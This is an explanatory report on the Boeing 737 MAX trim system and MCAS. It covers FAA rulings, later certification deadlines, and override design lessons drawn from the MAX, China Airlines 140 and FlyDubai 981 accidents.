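BALPA and Ethiopian Airlines wanted a single checklist for crews who have unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer at the same time. The FAA declined again, saying that a checklist must suit every failure that could lead to it. It had also tested the combination with several crews and found that, with the new software, the order of the two checklists was not critical. On both the checklists and the switches, the FAA relied on the software having already dealt with the stabilizer.

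The FAA confirms that the autopilot can still engage in some cases while a single stick shaker is running, as it did on flight 302. The Airspeed Unreliable checklist tells crews to disengage the autopilot and to use it again only after they have found a reliable airspeed.

### Simulator training

The FAA's new rules required US airline pilots to complete ground training and full flight simulator sessions before flying the redesigned aircraft. The FAA's list of exercises includes hand trimming, a demonstration of MCAS at high angles of attack, and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed.

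Two commenters pointed out that simulators did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The FAA took steps to verify that the operators of its approved MAX simulators had checked the wheel's force and travel, and barred any simulator that failed from being used for manual trim practice. These checks close a training gap that had hidden the problem for years, since a pilot who had only turned a light wheel in training would not have expected a heavy one.

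In September 2020, the FAA and the regulators of Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the procedures and the training at London's Gatwick Airport. The JATR had asked for ordinary pilots to help assess training, and the airline pilots who took part had varied experience, including a low-time pilot with a commercial licence. The FAA told other countries to treat the US training as a minimum, but it could not require them to do so.

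### Requests the FAA refused in 2020

Some 230 submissions reached the FAA on the draft directive. The NTSB broadly supported the changes to MCAS. Many others wanted more, and apart from the switches and the column, their main requests were these:

| Request | Who asked | The FAA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove MCAS | Families of the victims of flight 302, among others | The aircraft is safe and compliant with it |
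| A third source of AOA data | The families, BALPA and many others | The aircraft flies safely with MCAS off, so MCAS need not survive a sensor failure |
| A way to silence a false stick shaker | BALPA, APA, ALPA, Ethiopian Airlines and the UAE regulator | A false shaker distracts pilots but does not affect control |
| A way to silence a false overspeed warning | One commenter | Not related to the unsafe condition |
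| A light or message when MCAS is working normally | BALPA, the families and others | Pilots can see and hear the trim wheels turn |
| A procedure to extend the flaps after an MCAS failure | Two commenters | No longer needed, and could damage the flaps at high speed |

The FAA says the MAX doesn't meet the rules on column force without MCAS, but that it can fly safely when MCAS has failed. The FAA compares MCAS to an engine. An airliner must meet every rule with both engines running, and if it loses one, it must be able to continue and land. On that reading, a designer can let MCAS fail as long as it fails by switching off. The original MCAS did not meet this test because its most likely failure was to keep working on bad data.

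The FAA's answer about the trim wheels is its weakest. The Indonesian investigators thought that the crew of flight 610 might not have heard the wheel over the stick shaker. Failing to notice MCAS is much less dangerous on the redesigned aircraft than it was for that crew, which is a better reason for refusing the light than the one the FAA gave.

Critics also asked for the safety analysis of MCAS, its fault trees and the data on stalls. The FAA said that these were Boeing's property, that US law forbids its staff to disclose trade secrets, and that manufacturers might share less with it if it released them. It pointed to the nearly 100 pages of technical summary it had published and to how detailed many of the comments were. Outsiders could judge the logic of the redesign from that summary, and many did, but they could not check numbers such as the value of *L* or the forces on the column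 and wheel.

The families and the air traffic controllers' union NATCA raised concerns about the number of alarms. NATCA asked that the changed parts of the cockpit meet the current rule on crew alerts. The FAA had granted the MAX a partial exception from that rule, which requires designers, among other things, to minimise false alerts. The FAA replied that the MAX's alerting system was not substantially different from the NG's, which had a good service record.

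The crew of flight 302 had no switch to silence either the stick shaker or the overspeed warning. Pilots' groups proposed adding a checklist step telling crews to pull the shaker's circuit breaker. The FAA rejected the proposal because some pilots cannot reach the breakers from their seats, a pilot might pull the wrong one, and the Airspeed Unreliable checklist was already long. These are good reasons not to use the circuit breaker, but they are also reasons to give pilots a proper switch.

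### What Congress required, and what has changed by late 2026

Congress settled that question at the end of 2022 with a law that requires every MAX to have a synthetic "enhanced angle of attack" system and a means of shutting off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or the equivalent. A computer estimates the synthetic angle of attack from other measurements, without a vane. This gives the aircraft a third value that can show which of its two sensors is wrong when they disagree.

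FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) gives deadlines that depend on when the agency approves the largest model, the 737-10 or MAX 10, which it had not yet done. One year after that approval, the FAA must stop issuing first airworthiness certificates, which new aircraft need before they can fly, to any MAX whose design lacks the two features. Three years after the approval, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the changes.

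On 3 August 2026, the FAA approved the MAX 7, the smallest model in the family, after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). Before approving it, the FAA required updates to the flight control software and crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. By then, Boeing had finished test flights of the MAX 10, which covered the enhanced angle-of-attack (AOA) system, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

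The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). It is the first airliner the FAA has certified fully under a 2020 law, passed after the crashes, that requires more documentation of safety assessments and expected crew behavior. Shortly before the approval, the FAA reviewed a software problem with automated navigation during some missed approaches, in which a crew breaks off a landing, and decided it was not a safety concern. The resulting deadlines are October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

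Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs by the end of September 2026, and it may keep delivering aircraft without the new features for another year. Retrofitting 2,500 aircraft in three years means more than 800 a year, or about 16 a week. The work requires new software and parts, including a new cockpit panel, and Boeing's installation instructions come only after the MAX 10's approval, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. The FAA plans to monitor the deadline for aircraft registered in the United States. Boeing says it will make the enhanced AOA system standard across the family, so airlines elsewhere should get it too.

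The FAA mentions the enhanced AOA system in its notices but does not explain how the system weighs the three values or whether MCAS uses the third. The system may make little difference to trim, since MCAS already switches off when the two existing sensors disagree. It would mainly help the crew of a MAX with one bad sensor, who would no longer have to work out which side's readings to believe while the stick shaker is running. Until their aircraft are retrofitted, pilots of the existing fleet have the 2020 protections for the stabilizer but the same alarms as before.

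## How can a design leave an operator in command but unable to act?

The MAX's original trim system could leave a pilot with the authority to act but without the ability to. Under US rules, the captain has final authority over the operation of an aircraft. The captains of both MAX flights that crashed had that authority until the end, and their trim controls worked as the designers intended.

### What an override needs

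An override is any means by which an operator can take over from automation. For it to work, the operator has to:

- know that the automation is acting, and which control will stop it;
- be able to stop it without losing the means to correct what it has already done;
- have enough strength and enough control travel to make the correction;
- have enough time to finish before the correction becomes impossible.

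An override fails if any one of these is missing. The table applies them to the original MAX after a false MCAS activation.

| Control | Did crews know enough to use it? | Did it stop MCAS and leave a way to correct the mistrim? | Was there enough force or range? | Was there enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column, for elevator | Yes, by instinct | No | Only while the mistrim was small | Only until the pilots tired or the mistrim outgrew the elevator |
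| Column, for cutout | No; it worked on the NG, and nothing showed that MCAS bypassed it | No | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Thumb switches | Partly; the Lion Air crews did not know that MCAS would restart | Yes, if the pilot kept pressing until the aircraft was in trim | Yes | Yes, with a press of about 12.5 seconds for each full activation |
| Cutout switches | Partly; the checklist did not require crews to trim first | They stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches | Yes | Yes, if the crew had already trimmed |
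| Trim wheel | Partly; nobody had told crews that it might not turn | Yes, with the motor's power off | Not at flight 302's speed and mistrim | No; flight 302 needed about 40 turns |
| Extending the flaps | No; neither the manuals nor the 2018 directive mentioned it | Yes | Yes | Yes at low speed; at high speed it could damage the flaps |

The thumb switches came closest to meeting every condition. Their motor was strong enough and they could reverse the mistrim, but crews did not know how long they had to press them.

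### Why the backups failed together

Designers provide several overrides so that one remains if another fails. That protection is strongest when the failures are independent. Suppose that in one emergency in ten the crew fails to finish trimming with the thumb switches, and that in one in ten the trim wheel is too heavy to turn. If the two have nothing to do with each other, both fail in one emergency in a hundred. If the wheel is too heavy whenever the crew has not finished trimming, then

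P(both fail) = P(switches fail) × P(wheel fails, given that the switches failed) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The backup has added nothing. These numbers are invented, but the MAX's controls depended on each other in this way. While the pilots delayed trimming, MCAS added mistrim. The mistrim made them pull harder on the column, and the lower nose and high thrust raised the speed. The pull and the speed both increased the load on the jackscrew, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. Holding the column also took the hands and attention the crew needed to reduce thrust. When the wheel would not turn, they restored electric trim power, which also reconnected MCAS.

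The JATR distinguishes complicated systems, where effects are proportional to causes, from complex ones, where a small cause can have a very large effect. It argues that an aircraft alone may be only complicated, but an aircraft with its crew is complex, and that analytical tools made for complicated systems may not be enough. On flight 302, the small cause was a few missing seconds of nose-up trim.

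Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, slides from MIT research, raises the same doubt about the one-in-a-thousand factor in Boeing's hazard calculation, asking whether a false activation and flight outside the normal envelope are independent events. They are not, because a false activation pushes the nose down and the aircraft speeds up. Flight 302 passed its speed limit 81 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

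### Why the safety analysis missed the problem

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain the crews' lack of knowledge as a mismatch between the machine model, which describes how the system works, and the user model, which is what the pilot believes about it. They drew part of the trim system, including the column cutout and its MCAS bypass, as a diagram of states and transitions. An engineer with the diagram can predict the result of pulling the column every time, but the pilot may not know which system is trimming, so pulling the column seems to work sometimes and fail at other times for no reason.

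The researchers argue that designers who draw such diagrams early can find these gaps and close them with an alert or with training. Their account of the logic is solid, since it matches what the Indonesian investigators found. It is less certain that Boeing would have spotted the problem this way, because they drew their diagram after the accidents and knew where to look.

The same paper examines the handover on Lion Air 610. The captain had countered 21 activations without mentioning the trim to the first officer. He then handed over an aircraft that was in trim and flying normally, so the first officer may have had no idea how much work had kept it that way. The researchers also suggest that the constant stick shaker frightened the pilots and reduced their capacity to reason. This is plausible but can't be tested now. They base it on general research into anxiety and on signs in the cockpit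 recording, such as the first officer's trouble finding a checklist.

In slides on the industry's standards for safety assessment, Rose argues that engineers traditionally list an assumption when they have some doubt about it, so the ones nobody doubts can go unexamined. Boeing documented its assumption that a crew would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but not its further assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous. The trim actually moved in bursts. The standards also tell analysts to assume that crews follow documented procedures.

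Rose's MIT thesis tests a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on the systems involved in the accidents. STPA treats people and software alike as controllers, and the analyst asks how each of their actions could become unsafe. Applied to the crew of flight 302, its standard questions give:

- An action is missing: nobody reduces thrust.
- An action is harmful in the circumstances: the crew restore electric power while MCAS still has a false reading.
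- An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the crew cut out electric trim before the aircraft is in balance.
- An action ends too soon: the captain releases the thumb switch after two seconds.

None of these requires a broken component, so a method that starts from component failures can overlook them. The thesis found that STPA helped to check assumptions about crews and uncover new ones. But this analysis, like the state diagram, covered accidents that had already happened. An FAA report describes a joint project in which specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies studied whether STPA could be used in certification.

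Faulkner and Nicholson (2020) argue in *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* that small technical changes, made under economic pressure, can accidentally add up to a degree of autonomy. MCAS fits this description. Boeing raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, bypassed the column cutout and wired the two cutout switches together, and none of these changes alone let the software overpower a crew.

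### Does having a control make the pilot responsible?

The engineering consultancy Exponent argued for pilot responsibility eighteen days after the second crash. Its *Considerations for Aircraft Trim Control* (2019) points out that the trim wheel turns visibly whenever the motor runs and that runaway trim is a well-understood failure that pilots practise. A trained pilot could trim by hand, trim with the electric switches, or disable the motor.

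All three responses existed, and the Lion Air 043 crew used them and landed. Exponent also notes that the cutout switches disable all electric trim and leave the hand wheel, but it does not mention that the wheel might be too heavy to turn. A presentation hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, criticises the inference that if other pilots overcame a design flaw, the flaw cannot have caused the accident. That criticism is correct because a safe design has to work for nearly every crew, and Flight 043 proves only that a crew could survive the fault.

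Section 25.1302 of the US certification rules requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely use cockpit equipment, both separately and in combination with other systems. The JATR found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as needing to comply with the rule. No one had marked MCAS for extra human-factors scrutiny either, so its design had no human-factors tests.

### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

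Nearly 25 years before the MAX crashes, another crew used the control column to fight the movement of a trimming stabilizer. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, stalled and crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The details below come from the FAA's case study of the accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

In most modes, a pilot could disconnect the A300's autopilot by pushing or pulling the column with more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force. Airbus made an exception for the landing and go-around modes (a go-around is an abandoned landing, in which the aircraft climbs away). In those two modes:

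- A pilot who pushed the column moved the elevator, but the autopilot stayed on however hard the push.
- The autopilot used the stabilizer to return to its planned path, so a nose-down push led it to trim nose-up.
- The thumb switches for trim did nothing while the autopilot was in command.
- The sound that normally accompanied electric trim was off.
- Turning the trim wheel by hand would disconnect the automatic trim, if the pilot thought of it.

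The FAA does not explain the exception. Airbus may have wanted to keep an accidental nudge of the column from switching off the autopilot close to the ground. The operating manual said the override was meant to protect pilots against abnormal autopilot behaviour, and warned that opposing the autopilot in these modes could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

In the table, a more negative stabilizer angle means more nose-up.

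| Height | What happened | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 ft | The first officer, flying by hand, triggers the go-around lever by accident, and thrust rises | −5.3° |
| 1,040 ft | The aircraft levels off above the approach path; the captain tells him to cancel the mode and descend; he pushes the column and engages the autopilot, which enters go-around mode | Moving nose-up |
| 880 ft | The stabilizer reaches its limit; the first officer is pushing harder, and his trim switches have no effect | −12.3° |
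| 700 ft | The autopilot disconnects | −12.3° |
| 700 to 570 ft | The speed falls, and an automatic stall protection called alpha floor adds thrust, which raises the nose | −12.3° |
| 510 ft | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward; the nose still rises, and he attempts a go-around with more thrust | Near the limit |
| 1,730 ft | The nose reaches about 53 degrees up, and the aircraft stalls | Near the limit |

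The stabilizer moved 7 degrees, nearly as far as three full MCAS activations would move it. Its area was about three times that of the elevator, and even a full push on the column could not offset the movement.

Once the autopilot was off, the electric trim worked again. The captain used it only briefly, which suggests he did not know the stabilizer's position. The indicators showing it were beside the pilots' knees in a dark cockpit. For most of flight 302, by contrast, the crew knew the aircraft was out of trim but had cut the power to the switches that could correct it.

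The A300 case is also a reason to doubt that describing MCAS in the manual would have been enough to prevent the MAX crashes. Airbus had printed a warning about this hazard, and the crew still pushed against the autopilot for about 30 seconds.

Crews of Airbus A300 and A310 aircraft had already run into the same conflict in flight in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and all three crews survived. In 1989, near Helsinki, the nose rose above 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel. In 1991, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, then climbed and stalled four times before its crew regained control.

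In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The first officer of flight 140 was well above 400 feet when he pushed against the autopilot, so the modification would probably have disconnected the autopilot in time.

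### What changed after Nagoya

FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that the Japanese investigators criticised the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew's errors and training. The FAA's case study describes the investigation as mainly about crew error, but the investigators also asked for design changes, including better autopilot disconnection, protection against mistrim and a clearer warning of stabilizer movement.

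France ordered the modification in August 1994. On 2 November the FAA gave US operators ten days to add a warning to the flight manual and sixty days to modify the computers. After the modification, the autopilot would also disconnect at 15 kilograms of force in the landing and go-around modes. The NTSB had recommended that the autopilot disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and that an alert sound whenever the stabilizer moved, regardless of what moved it.

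The general rule came later, in 2006, when the FAA revised its autopilot standards for new designs and added provisions on override, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006). Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override force".

That sentence describes what went wrong at Nagoya and much of what went wrong on the MAX. But the rule applies to the autopilot, and MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so a manufacturer could meet its wording and still build a function that trimmed against a pilot's pull. The JATR asked the FAA to review the MAX's compliance with this section, among others.

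### FlyDubai 981: when the pilot trims the aircraft into a dive

Pilots also make fatal trim inputs, which is a reason not to let them override the automation in every case. On 19 March 2016, a FlyDubai Boeing 737-800, an NG model without MCAS, crashed at Rostov-on-Don in Russia, killing all 62 people on board.

The captain was making his second go-around in bad weather. The Fiji Times' *Report cites pilot error in 2016 Flydubai plane crash in Russia* explains that the aircraft was light and at maximum thrust, so its nose tended to rise. The captain pushed the column forward despite reminders from the co-pilot. He then held the thumb switches nose-down for 12 seconds. The stabilizer moved from 6.5 units to 1.5 at a height of about 900 metres, according to 50SkyShades' *Russian interim report details last moments of Flydubai Boeing 737 crash*. That is

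5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.42 degrees a second,

faster than MCAS, and as far as two full MCAS activations. The aircraft hit the ground at about 340 knots with its nose 50 degrees down, according to Aviation Week's *Investigation Reveals Cautionary Advice*. The Russian-led investigators attributed the crash to the captain's errors and thought it highly likely that he was not psychologically prepared for the second approach, as Interfax (2019) reported.

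The captain's controls responded to his inputs. The column cutout did not stop the trim because it acts only when trim opposes the column, and he was pushing forward while trimming nose-down. The co-pilot might have stopped the stabilizer by pressing his own switches nose-up, since opposing presses on a 737 cancel out, but he would have had only seconds to work out what was happening.

A time limit on the thumb switches might have saved FlyDubai flight 981, but it could have kept a MAX crew from recovering. Flight 302 needed about 12 more seconds of nose-up trim when its crew cut power to the trim motor, almost exactly the length of the press that brought down flight 981. To tell the two presses apart, software would have to estimate whether the stabilizer was moving towards balance or away from it, and a faulty sensor could corrupt that estimate. A loud warning during any long press would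 carry less risk, because the pilot could ignore it.

### Who should prevail, and when?

Suppose the automation and the pilot disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the automation is right. Let *S* be the harm if the pilot wrongly overrides it, and *F* the harm if it wrongly overrides the pilot. Letting the automation prevail is the better choice only if

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

There is a good case for letting alpha floor prevail under this test. If an aircraft is about to stall near the ground, *S* is the loss of the aircraft, so the function is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. It can still do harm, as it did at Nagoya, where the extra thrust raised the nose when the crew could not push it down.

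The case for the original MCAS was much weaker. A false activation could destroy the aircraft, so *F* was very large. One sensor could trigger it, and airline pilots seldom reach a high angle of attack, so *p* was doubtful. *S* was small if the FAA is right that the MAX flies safely without MCAS. The 2020 redesign raised *p* by comparing the sensors and lowered *F* by limiting the stabilizer's total movement.

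*S* could have been larger than this if MCAS helped to prevent stalls, and the JATR could not rule out that MCAS and the related functions worked as a stall protection system. But the JATR noted that, under FAA guidance, a stall identification system is not acceptable if a single failure can set it off by mistake. MCAS therefore needed a second sensor to meet the guidance if it was that important for preventing stalls, and otherwise Boeing had little reason to let it trim against a pilot who was pulling back.
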